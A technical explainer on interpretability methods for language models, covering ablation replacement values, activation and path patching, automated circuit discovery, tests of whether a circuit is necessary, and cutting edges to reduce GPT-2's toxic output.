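Let $a(x)$ be the signal on input $x$, let $D$ be a set of reference inputs, and let $M_c(x)$ be the model's output when the constant $c$ replaces the signal. The four common replacement values are:

| Replacement | Value | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Everything, including what never varies | Nothing |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}[a(x')]$ | What varies across $D$ | What is constant across $D$ |
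| Resample | $a(x')$ for another input $x'$ | What is particular to $x$ | What $x$ and $x'$ share, plus information about $x'$ |
| Optimal constant | $\arg\min_c \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,L(M_c(x),M(x))$ | What varies across $D$ | The constant that least disturbs the output |

The choice of $D$ matters as much as the choice of row. Some prompts require GPT-2 to name the person who receives the flowers. An average over such prompts removes the particular names but keeps the information that a name comes next. An average over ordinary web text would remove most of that information too.

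Resampling, which is the same operation as patching, can take the replacement signal from a random input or from a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with other names. A matched prompt keeps the model closer to its normal state, but the replacement still carries information about the original input.

A short calculation shows when zero should be worse than resampling. (It is a derivation, not a published result.) Let $\bar a$ be the average signal and $V$ its total variance. The expected squared distance between the true signal and its replacement is

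$$|\bar a|^2+V\ \text{ for zero},\qquad V\ \text{ for the mean},\qquad 2V\ \text{ for a random resample}.$$

Replacing the signal with zero therefore gives a larger error than resampling whenever $|\bar a|^2$ exceeds $V$. For the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, $|\bar a|^2$ is about 330 times $V$. If the signal's mean is zero, replacing it with zero is the same as replacing it with the mean, and resampling gives a larger error than either.

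Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama report in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) that attention neurons mostly belong to the second group. They disabled a random half of these neurons in Mistral 7B, which normally predicts 60.1% of next tokens correctly. Accuracy fell to 51.3% when they replaced each neuron's output with its most common value, 49.7% with its average, 48.0% with zero, and between 17.9% and 27.0% with resampled values. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so they disrupted the model more than values from a matched prompt would. No method was best in every test. With 90% of the attention neurons disabled in RoBERTa, an older model, accuracy was 11.2% with zeros and 6.4% with the most common values.

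A replacement's distance from the original signal only roughly predicts the damage it causes, because later components respond non-linearly. The mean is guaranteed to be the best constant replacement only under special conditions, such as a squared-error loss and a linear response to the signal.

### How the replacement changes the circuit

Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer to show that whether an edge matters can depend entirely on the replacement value. A program had compiled the model's weights from code, so they knew exactly what each part did. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

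One edge runs from the input directly to the attention head in the second layer, and the model uses it only for the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling the edge preserves them, and the edge seems unnecessary. Zeroing the edge removes the positions, which makes the edge seem essential.

Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods on this model and another compiled one. They took the edges needed under zeroing as the correct answer, but the searches used or approximated resampling, and none fully recovered those edges. Miller and colleagues instead took the edges needed under resampling as the correct answer, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges rather than nodes. All three methods then recovered the correct edges perfectly.

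Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in GPT-2's circuit for the names task. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers block everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. The circuit's discoverers had described it as a set of edges, but they tested it by blocking nodes, replacing their outputs with averages. They reported that the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. When Miller and colleagues instead blocked the edges outside the circuit, scores rose substantially and the median was well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

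The two tests differ because blocking nodes leaves open every connection between the circuit's nodes, including those not in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured a related gap on a copying task in five Pythia models. Keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's source nodes, instead of only the selected ones, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A node-level test is therefore poor evidence about a particular set of connections.

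Resampling also gave the names circuit lower scores than averaging did, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Scores rose when averaging used more prompts, and they varied widely between individual prompts.

A task about athletes shows how resampling can insert a wrong answer. Pythia-2.8B has to name an athlete's sport from three options. When Miller and colleagues replaced every signal in the model with its average, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they resampled every signal from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because the model now had good evidence for the wrong sport.

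Senthil Kumar later ran into the same problem after finding circuits by resampling and then testing some of them with averages. Two circuits for completing a Python function's documentation, one in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00, while one for the same task in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. The pattern suggests that results become more sensitive to the replacement value as more edges are blocked.

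Some measurements vary less with the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares ways of finding backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. Ranking heads by the effect of disabling them one at a time scored 0.603 when their outputs were replaced with zeros, 0.753 with averages and 0.691 with resampled values, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's own ranking, which takes other disabled heads into account, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 whatever the replacement.

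### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), a later paper by *Circuit Breaking*'s first author, addresses this problem directly. Li and Janson ask how well a model could have performed without a component. They argue that ordinary ablation mixes two kinds of damage: deletion, which is the loss of the information the component carried, and spoofing, which is the insertion of false information. Spoofing makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts it into a state that never occurred in training.

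Suppose a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If blocking the component only removes its information, the model should give each answer a probability of 0.5. If the component instead receives its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

Optimal ablation replaces the signal with the constant that keeps the model's output as close as possible to the original. Gradient descent finds this constant, starting from the signal's average. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better. To prove this, let $g(c)$ be the expected loss with the constant $c$. A random replacement $A$ has an expected loss of $\mathbb{E}[g(A)]$, which is an average of values of $g$ and so can't be lower than the minimum of $g$. Any loss beyond this minimum from using zeros, averages or random resampling must therefore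 come from spoofing, since the best constant carries no more information about the input than they do.

Li and Janson tested this on the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, again with the names task. For the median component, the rise in loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the rise under zeroing, 33.0% of that under averaging and 17.7% of that under resampling. By their argument, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from inserting the zero rather than from losing the signal.

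Fitted constants also work for cut edges. With them, the best circuit of 1,000 edges had a 62% lower loss than with averages and an 88% lower loss than with resampling. Li and Janson fit one constant per node, so every component cut off from that node receives the same value, although each edge could have its own constant.

A low loss under optimal ablation doesn't prove that the original model used the remaining circuit, because, as Li and Janson acknowledge, the fitted constants may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. Some components may also have no neutral value, because every possible output conveys specific information to later components. The best constant for one edge also depends on which other edges are cut, so Li and Janson adjust the constants while they search for the circuit. *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, uses a simpler version that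 fits a constant for each component in advance, so the constants can't adapt to the final set of cuts.

### A 57% effect that disappeared

In May 2026, an independent researcher tried to find which attention head in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B drives a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into parts that people can often interpret. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its average raised the activation by 7%. Replacing the output of any other head in the layer with its average didn't produce a large cut either.

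The researcher concluded that the apparent one-head circuit was an artefact of zeroing, since heads never output exactly zero during training. That is plausible, but the average came from the same test sequences, which all contained a repetition. If head 3 contributes a steady signal whenever text repeats, the average would preserve that signal and hide its importance. An average over ordinary text would help distinguish the two explanations.

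The disagreement appeared with three separately trained autoencoders, but only in one layer of one model, and the researcher did not try resampling. Zeroing and averaging gave similar results for a different feature, which fell by about 30% when the researcher disabled head 6 with either method.

### Choosing a value for an edit

Removing a behaviour is a different aim from measuring a component, and the least disruptive replacement value is not always the right one. In the worked example from the previous section, the region outputs 0, 2 or 6 with equal probability, and the harmful reader outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(r-3)$, so it does harm only when the signal is 6. The following results for cutting only the edge to that reader are derived from the example and are not published findings.

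| Value sent to the harmful reader | Harmful output |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Average over all inputs (8/3) | 0 |
| Average over harmful inputs only (6) | 3 on every input |
| Resampled from a random input | 3 a third of the time, on any input |
| Constant fitted to all inputs (4) | 1 on every input |
| Constant fitted to harmless inputs only (anything up to 3) | 0 |

A constant fitted to all inputs fails because it is chosen to match the original model's behaviour, including the harmful part. For example, if the component that receives the signal originally outputs 0, 0 and 3, the constant output with the smallest squared error is their average, 1. Anyone editing the model should therefore compute averages and fitted constants on text that doesn't show the unwanted behaviour, then test separately whether the behaviour is gone.

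The replacement value can also make an edit look better or worse than it is. Zeros may reduce toxic text only because they damage the model's writing in general, and a loss of ordinary ability may disappear when the editor uses averages instead. Repeating the same cut with a second replacement value helps expose both problems. Li and Subramani ran their main experiments with zeros and repeated them with averages for this reason. Cutting an equal number of random edges is another useful check.

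Small edits may be less sensitive to the choice of replacement, if Senthil Kumar's pattern holds. The toxicity edit in *Circuit Breaking* cuts only 12 of GPT-2's edges, whereas isolating a circuit means blocking nearly all of them. But a small edit isn't always safe, since zeroing four values ruined LLaMA2-7B.

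## Finding the connections that carry a behaviour

An editor who wants to cut a harmful connection first has to find it. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections if each attention head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately, and CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, has 3.88 million. Most search methods use activation patching or approximate it.

### Patching a node, an edge and a path

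Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, work with pairs of prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet", which a model should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which it should continue with "is". The first is the clean prompt and the second is the corrupted one. The score is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". Patching one attention head takes three runs:

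1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the score.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, record the score and store the head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the stored one. Let all later components compute as usual, and record the score.

Suppose the three scores are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.2 (invented numbers). The patch lowered the score by 0.3, out of a gap of 1 between the two prompts, so the head carries roughly 30% of what distinguishes them. To compare tasks, Hanna and colleagues rescale the result to

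$$\frac{m-b'}{b-b'},$$

where $b$ is the clean score, $b'$ the corrupted score and $m$ the score after patching. Here it is 0.7. A value of 1 means that the model behaves as it does on the clean prompt, and 0 means that it behaves as if it had read the corrupted one. When researchers patch everything outside a circuit, they call this number the circuit's faithfulness.

A patch from a matched prompt leaves in place whatever the two prompts share, such as the signal that a verb comes next, so the measurement can't detect that shared information.

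Inserting corrupted values into a clean run is called noising. Researchers can also do the reverse, called denoising, by inserting clean values into a corrupted run and checking whether the behaviour comes back. Makou and colleagues describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient.

To patch a single edge, the researcher inserts the stored output only into one chosen receiver's summed input. The change then spreads along all of that receiver's outgoing connections, so an edge's score combines the effects of every path that runs through it.

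Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, separate the paths by giving each one its own copy of the input. Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that add their outputs to a running sum:

$$G(x)=f_1\big(f_0(x)+x\big)+f_0(x)+x .$$

The input appears four times, once for each path, so they number the copies:

$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3)=f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0 .$$

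Changing only $x_3$ patches the path that runs through both layers. For example, suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ is a ReLU, the clean input is 1, and the corrupted input is 0. The clean output is 6. Patching the edge from the input to $f_0$ changes both $x_1$ and $x_3$ and lowers the output to 2. Patching $x_3$ alone lowers it to 4.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test the standard account of induction, in which an earlier head helps a later one continue a repeated sequence. They studied two induction heads in a small two-layer model. On their scale, 100% means the proposed paths reproduce the model's loss on every token, and 0% means they do no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter. The standard paths scored 28.2%, so cutting only those would probably leave much of the behaviour in place. Adding paths through the other first-layer heads raised the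 score to only 48.6%.

Isolating Path Effects, a method that Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) present in *IPE*, removes one path by passing a correction along it. If the path runs from $a$ through $b$ and $c$ to the output, the corrections are

$$\Delta_a=-f_a(x_a),\qquad \Delta_b=f_b(x_b+\Delta_a)-f_b(x_b),\qquad \Delta_c=f_c(x_c+\Delta_b)-f_c(x_c).$$

Each correction reaches only the next component on the path, and the last one goes straight to the output. The search works backwards from the output and extends a partial path only if the path's effect so far exceeds a threshold. On the names task in GPT-2, the method recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the circuit that researchers had worked out by hand, but only 47.6% of the edges. The *MIB* benchmark measures the distance between circuit and model, so lower scores are better. On GPT-2, a version of the method that used corrupted prompts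 scored 0.02, as good as patching every edge. On the same task in the larger Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.57, while the best method scored 0.01. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few edges for a model with so many more layers.

In all these procedures, the inserted values last for one run. Patching becomes an edit only if the program makes the replacement on every input. In an experiment, the replacement value can come from a corrupted prompt that the researcher prepared to match the original, but an ordinary user's message has no matching prompt. A permanent cut therefore needs a value that doesn't depend on one, such as an average or a fitted constant.

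### Blocking attention between tokens

Because only attention moves information between token positions, researchers can also cut the route from one position to another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, called attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. To block information from flowing from position $c$ to position $r$, they set the corresponding entry of the attention mask to minus infinity in every head of a layer, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. The method needs no replacement value, but it increases each head's attention weights on the other tokens.

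One experiment used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". It blocked the last position from reading either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words, across nine neighbouring layers at a time in a 48-layer GPT-2 and five at a time in the 28-layer GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to collect the relation ("is owned by") first and the subject later.

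*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) repeated the experiment on Mamba models, which use a different mechanism from standard attention. Blocking the subject in the later middle layers again caused a marked drop. *VLA-Trace* (2026) applied knockout to models that turn images and instructions into actions. It also blocked windows of layers, because information can bypass a single blocked layer through the residual stream.

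*Back to the Question* (2026) uses knockout to correct errors in models that answer wrongly when the prompt includes distracting images. It stops other tokens from attending to those images in a band of middle layers, without changing the weights, and counts how many wrong answers become right. If the block were left in place, it would be a broad edit, because it stops other tokens from getting any of the information in the image tokens at those layers, regardless of which component wrote it.

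### Searching millions of edges

Patching every edge separately takes at least one run per edge. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts with the whole graph and works from the output towards the input. At each node, it replaces the value on one incoming edge with the corrupted value and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, using KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, the algorithm permanently removes the edge and tests the next one in the smaller graph.

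Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small gives higher probability to end years after 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an edge it has removed, so the result can depend on the order of the tests, as it did in one of their experiments.

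Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids testing the edges one by one. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, it estimates the change in the loss $L$ as

$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiver's input on the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every edge in the model.

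EAP's estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with the signal, so it can miss an important edge. Suppose the loss is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-z)$, with a clean signal of $z=2$ and a corrupted signal of $z=0$. Corrupting the signal raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $z=2$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

Hanna and colleagues fixed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ steps and average the gradient over the blends:

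$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\Big).$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ without a subscript are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. If the signal in the small example moves evenly from 0 to 2 over five steps, the gradient is −1 at the first two steps and 0 at the rest. The average gradient is −0.4, so the score is 0.8, close to the true change of 1. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Circuits found by patching each edge directly were sometimes better than both.

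EAP and ACDC evaluate edges one at a time. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) instead evaluate them all together in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. They freeze the model's weights and give each edge a switch between 0 and 1, which sets the mix of clean and corrupted signal. Gradient descent adjusts the switches to turn off as many edges as possible while keeping the model's predictions the same. The researchers then round each switch to 0 or 1. Every receiver needs its own mixture, so the program must store all earlier outputs separately, which takes more memory. On a version of the names task with many sentence patterns, the method found a circuit that was as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. In CodeLlama-13B, it found a circuit that matched the full model's performance on a logic task with 0.04% of the edges, or roughly 1,550.

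All these methods usually treat an edge as the same connection at every token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can hide important edges. If an edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, the scores sum to zero and the edge looks irrelevant. An edge that matters a great deal at one position can also rank below one that matters slightly everywhere. On the names task in GPT-2 small, letting scores cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while changing only the sample of prompts changed 3.9%. On the task about years, scoring each position separately gave equally faithful circuits with far fewer edges.

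To handle prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues label stretches of text by their role, such as "subject", and match stretches with the same role. An editor could likewise cut an edge only at the positions where it does harm, but on ordinary text this would need a detector to find those positions.

### Why a sufficient circuit may be the wrong thing to cut

ACDC and Edge Pruning look for a small set of edges that can reproduce a behaviour. An editor needs a set whose removal stops it, and the two can differ. Suppose a region $R$ sends a signal to $A$ and $B$, which both pass it on to a harmful reader $H$:

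```
        A
      ↗   ↘
    R       H
      ↘   ↗
        B
```

Let $R$ output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. $A$ and $B$ copy what they receive, and $H$ outputs $\min(1,\,A+B)$, so a 1 from either $A$ or $B$ is enough to make $H$ output 1. The results below follow from this setup and are not published findings.

| Edges cut and filled with 0 | $A$ | $B$ | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
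| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $R\to A$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $R\to B$ and $B\to H$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $R\to A$ and $R\to B$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $A\to H$ and $B\to H$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If ACDC tests $A\to H$ first, it discards the edge because removing it changes nothing. $B\to H$ is then essential, and the search returns the route through $B$. That circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour on its own. But when the editor cuts both of its edges in the original model, $H$ still outputs 1 because the route through $A$ is intact.

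A cut that works must include at least one edge from each route. Four pairs of edges do this, and their side effects differ. Cutting $R\to A$ and $R\to B$ removes the signal from $A$ and $B$, which may use it for other purposes, while cutting $A\to H$ and $B\to H$ leaves $A$ and $B$ unchanged. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general duality between circuits and small "blocking" subgraphs. In this example, the duality means that a set of edges blocks the behaviour if and only if it shares an edge with every sufficient circuit.

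Noising one edge at a time misses both routes here, since no single cut changes the output. Denoising finds them, because restoring either route in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. When $H$ needs both signals, noising either edge has an effect, but denoising only one has none.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these cases OR and AND gates, and add a third type, ADDER, where each signal contributes separately. They searched GPT-2 small in both directions at once, on three tasks and with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the resulting circuits damaged performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. But the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful in isolation, so a test of sufficiency could not have distinguished them. The OR gates nearly always joined components with the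 same function, as expected of backups.

EAP also misses both routes in the four-node example, because $H$ is flat around its clean input. EAP-IG can find them, because blending the prompts weakens $A$ and $B$ at the same time. With five steps, it gives each edge a score of magnitude 0.4.

Testing combinations of edges soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and a behaviour with three routes needs at least three cuts. *Circuit Breaking* instead trains the switches to make the behaviour fail, using examples of bad text. Cutting more edges isn't always more effective. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which a network uses exclusive-or to combine the outputs of three components, $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the result is $x_2$. Removing one copy breaks the computation, but removing both restores it.

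Parallel routes also occur in large models. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, a strip of panels that each contain a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The model works out which panel to read at the word "star", and the information then travels to the colon where the answer begins. The researchers blocked attention along that route:

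| Attention blocked | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| Colon to the shape word | 99.7% |
| Tokens in between to the shape word | 90.6% |
| Both | 25.3% |
| 16 "relay" heads at the colon, to all text | 7.8% |

Someone who tested only one of the first two blocks could conclude that the shape word hardly matters. The last block is more effective because it acts on the relay heads, which collect the information whether it comes directly from the shape word or through the tokens in between. Blocking 16 random heads from the same layers left 99.8% of answers intact.

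The model also has two ways to read the letter itself. At the colon, 32 "gaze" heads read it from the image, but earlier tokens read it too. Gandikota and colleagues found that 98.5% of answers stayed correct when they blocked every head at the colon from reading the image, and 96.4% when they blocked the earlier tokens instead. Blocking both the earlier tokens and the gaze heads left only 2.6% correct. They conclude that the gaze heads are "sufficient but not necessary".

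Sufficient circuits can also vary between searches. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on a copying task and found structurally different circuits that did the same computation. An editor who cuts the first circuit found is therefore relying partly on chance.

### A test of necessity

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) tested necessity directly in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. Their task concerns animacy, the difference between people and things. "The victim was examined by the" should be followed by a person, and "The victim was blinded by the" by a thing or an event. The score is the model's average logit over roughly 400 to 450 nouns for people minus its average over a similar number of inanimate nouns.

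The researchers ranked the connections in four models with EAP-IG and first looked for circuits sufficient to reproduce the behaviour. In Qwen 3 4B, a circuit needed 12,017 connections, 1.74% of the total, to reach a faithfulness of 85%. The other three models needed 7% to 13% of their connections.

They then started from the full model and cut only the 20 highest-ranked connections, filling each with its value from the corrupted prompt. For comparison, they did the same with consecutive groups of 20 from ranks 21 to 200, and with 100 random sets of 20 from the same range. The table shows the faithfulness that remained after cutting the top 20, the most damaging consecutive group, or the most damaging random set.

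| Model | Top 20 | Worst consecutive group | Worst random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

Reproducing the behaviour in Qwen took about 600 times as many connections as stopping it. This makes sense if many of the connections work in series or have to act together, because cutting one can then disable the rest. The comparison sets show that cutting 20 highly ranked connections doesn't always stop the behaviour. They don't show that all 20 are needed, or that no other set would work, because none of them mixed top-ranked connections with lower-ranked ones.

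To look for a backup circuit, Punzo and colleagues removed the top 20 connections and ran the search again on what was left. The best new circuit in Qwen reached a faithfulness of only 0.016, and the highest in any model was 0.056. They acknowledge that the search could have missed a backup that is spread over many more connections, or one that only a different objective or dataset would reveal.

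The result is strong evidence that a small cut can stop a behaviour, but weaker evidence that the cut would make a good edit. As in the task about athletes, the replacement values introduced the opposite answer, so a faithfulness near 0 means that the model now expects a thing after "examined by the", not that it has lost its preference. A neutral replacement might have had a smaller effect.

The location of the cut matters too. One of the most important connections runs from the input to the MLP block in the first layer, where information about the verb enters the network. Every route that uses this information may pass through that point, which would explain why so few cuts are enough. But other behaviours that depend on the verb probably use the same connection, and a score for animacy alone doesn't measure the effect on them.

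## Learning a small set of connections to cut

Targeted edge ablation, which Li and colleagues presented at a workshop of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses gradient descent to choose which edges to cut. The method adjusts a switch on every edge so that the model gets worse at the unwanted behaviour, stays good at ordinary text and loses as few connections as possible. Ranking edges by their importance to one behaviour, by contrast, ignores whatever else those edges do.

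### The training objective

Let $E$ be the set of edges to cut and $G_{-E}$ the model without them. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(G_{-E},D_{\text{train}})-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(G_{-E},D_{\text{bad}})+\lambda R(E).$$

The first term is the loss on ordinary text. The second is the loss on examples of the bad behaviour, weighted by the constant $\alpha$. It is subtracted, so predicting those examples badly lowers the total. $R(E)$ grows with the number of cuts, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

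To make the search practical, Li and colleagues let each edge be partly cut during training. The switch in the mask formula, written $w_e$ here, can take any value between 0 and 1, so the receiver gets $w_e v_A+(1-w_e)\mu_A$. At $w_e=0.7$, it gets 70% of the true signal and 30% of the replacement. All switches start at 1, so training begins with the unedited model. The search first finds a set of cuts that breaks the behaviour. As the penalty weight $\lambda$ increases, the search reopens edges that don't need to be cut to break it. At the end, every switch at or below a threshold becomes 0 and the rest become 1. The program applies these cuts whenever the model runs.

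Rounding can undo part of the edit, since a switch at 0.6 may open fully when the edit relied on it being partly closed. In their digit experiment, Li and colleagues discouraged such intermediate values with the penalty $\sum_e\sqrt{1-w_e}$. The penalty is about 1.41 for half-cutting two edges and 1 for cutting one completely.

For GPT-2, the paper gives the penalty as $\sum_e w_e$, weighted by $\lambda(t)=(t-20)/10000$ at training time $t$. That sum is largest when nothing is cut, so the penalty would reward cutting once $t$ passes 20, contrary to the paper's stated aim. The intended formula is probably $\sum_e(1-w_e)$. With that correction, the penalty favours cuts while $t$ is below 20 and then increasingly discourages them, which fits the paper's description. It doesn't specifically discourage half-cut edges, however, because two of them incur the same penalty as one fully cut edge.

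### Removing toxic text from GPT-2

Li and colleagues used 10,000 samples of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, as ordinary text. Their bad examples were posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board with a toxicity score above 0.9 from Perspective, Google's automatic classifier.

Two masks were trained on GPT-2 small. One used zeros as replacement values and cut 12 edges, about 0.1% of the total. The other used averages and cut 84 edges. The second mask also had a lower $\alpha$, 0.15 instead of 0.2, so the difference can't be attributed to the replacement value alone.

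Three methods that edit the model's weights served as comparisons. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict toxic text badly and does nothing to preserve its performance on other text. Joint fine-tuning trains the model to predict toxic text badly and ordinary text well, as the mask's training does, but without a penalty on cuts. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model to be more toxic, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights.

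| Model | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on web text | Loss on web text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
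| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.013 | 21.339 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

The toxicity columns show the average score that Detoxify, another automatic classifier, gave the model's completions. The "worst prompts" are those where the unedited model's completion scored above 0.9.

Cutting 12 edges lowered average toxicity by 28%, and cutting 84 lowered it by 38%, with almost no harm to performance on ordinary text. Joint fine-tuning nearly eliminated toxic completions and did equally little harm, except on ordinary text that followed something toxic. There the loss rose from 4.617 to 7.402, and perplexity from about 101 to about 1,640. The jointly fine-tuned model would probably respond to an insult with nonsense, and its toxicity score may be so low partly because some of its text is too garbled to be toxic. Gradient ascent certainly produces garbled text, because its loss on ordinary web text is worse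 than the 10.8 it would get by guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

The edit may not explain all of the drop in toxicity on the worst prompts. Li and colleagues chose these prompts because the original model had just produced very toxic completions for them. If the model samples its completions at random, the *unedited* model would also score lower on average on a second attempt. The scores for all toxic prompts don't have this problem.

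The toxicity scores also don't match the paper's own definition of success, which is a high loss on toxic text. By that measure the cuts did very little. The 12-edge cut raised the loss by 0.07, and the 84-edge cut lowered it slightly. On the toxic passages that the original model predicted best, with a loss below 5, the average loss rose from 4.435 to 4.486 with 12 cuts and to 4.470 with 84. If 5 is the threshold for having a behaviour, both edited models still have it. The paper says that the 12-edge cut beats task arithmetic on every measure, but in its table task arithmetic does better on both measures of toxic loss.

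One possible explanation is that toxic passages consist mostly of ordinary words. An edit that makes a few slurs less likely could change what the model writes a lot while barely changing the average loss over a whole passage. The cut would then be useful for getting politer completions, but it wouldn't mean the model had lost its ability to predict toxic text.

### Removing one digit from a classifier

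The second experiment gives a cleaner result. Li and colleagues trained a small network with about 38,000 edges on handwritten digits, then used 30 examples of a "3" to remove its ability to recognise that digit.

Cutting the 50 edges leading into the output neuron for "3" is an easy way to stop the network recognising that digit, but it proves nothing. To rule it out, Li and colleagues merged the digits into pairs, leaving five output neurons instead of ten. The neuron for "3" now handled another digit too, so cutting all its inputs would have stopped the network recognising either one. The mask had to cut connections that helped the network recognise a "3" but that the network could do without for the other digit.

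It cut 400 edges, about 1% of the total. Accuracy on new images of "3" fell from near-perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five labels. Accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 97%.

This is good evidence that a mask can separate two functions that share an output. Still, the average error rate on the other nine digits tripled, and the digit paired with "3" is most at risk. If all of the added errors were on that digit, its accuracy would have dropped by about 18 points.

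### The case for cutting over fine-tuning

Li and colleagues give two reasons to prefer cuts. The first is that a mask has limited expressive power. A model with over 100 million weights can easily memorise a small set of bad examples and do badly only on those. The objective encourages this, because ordinary web text contains some toxic writing that the model is rewarded for predicting well. A mask can memorise much less, since specifying 12 edges out of 11,611 takes only about 133 bits (calculated from the size of the graph). The edit therefore has to rely on divisions that already exist in the model.

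In the experiment, joint fine-tuning didn't lead to the memorisation we would expect from this argument. It greatly reduced toxicity even on prompts outside its training data, perhaps because Li and colleagues stopped the training early. But it generalised too far and damaged the model's response to anything that followed toxic text. The masks avoided this damage, so their limited expressive power may well be an advantage, but for a different reason.

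The comparison with joint fine-tuning is also uneven, because fine-tuning removed far more toxicity. Gentler fine-tuning might have done less damage. Task arithmetic is a closer match because it left about as much toxicity as the 12-edge cut, but it raised the loss on web text by 0.163, compared with 0.016 for the cut. This is the best evidence in the paper for cutting, although it compares only one setting of each method.

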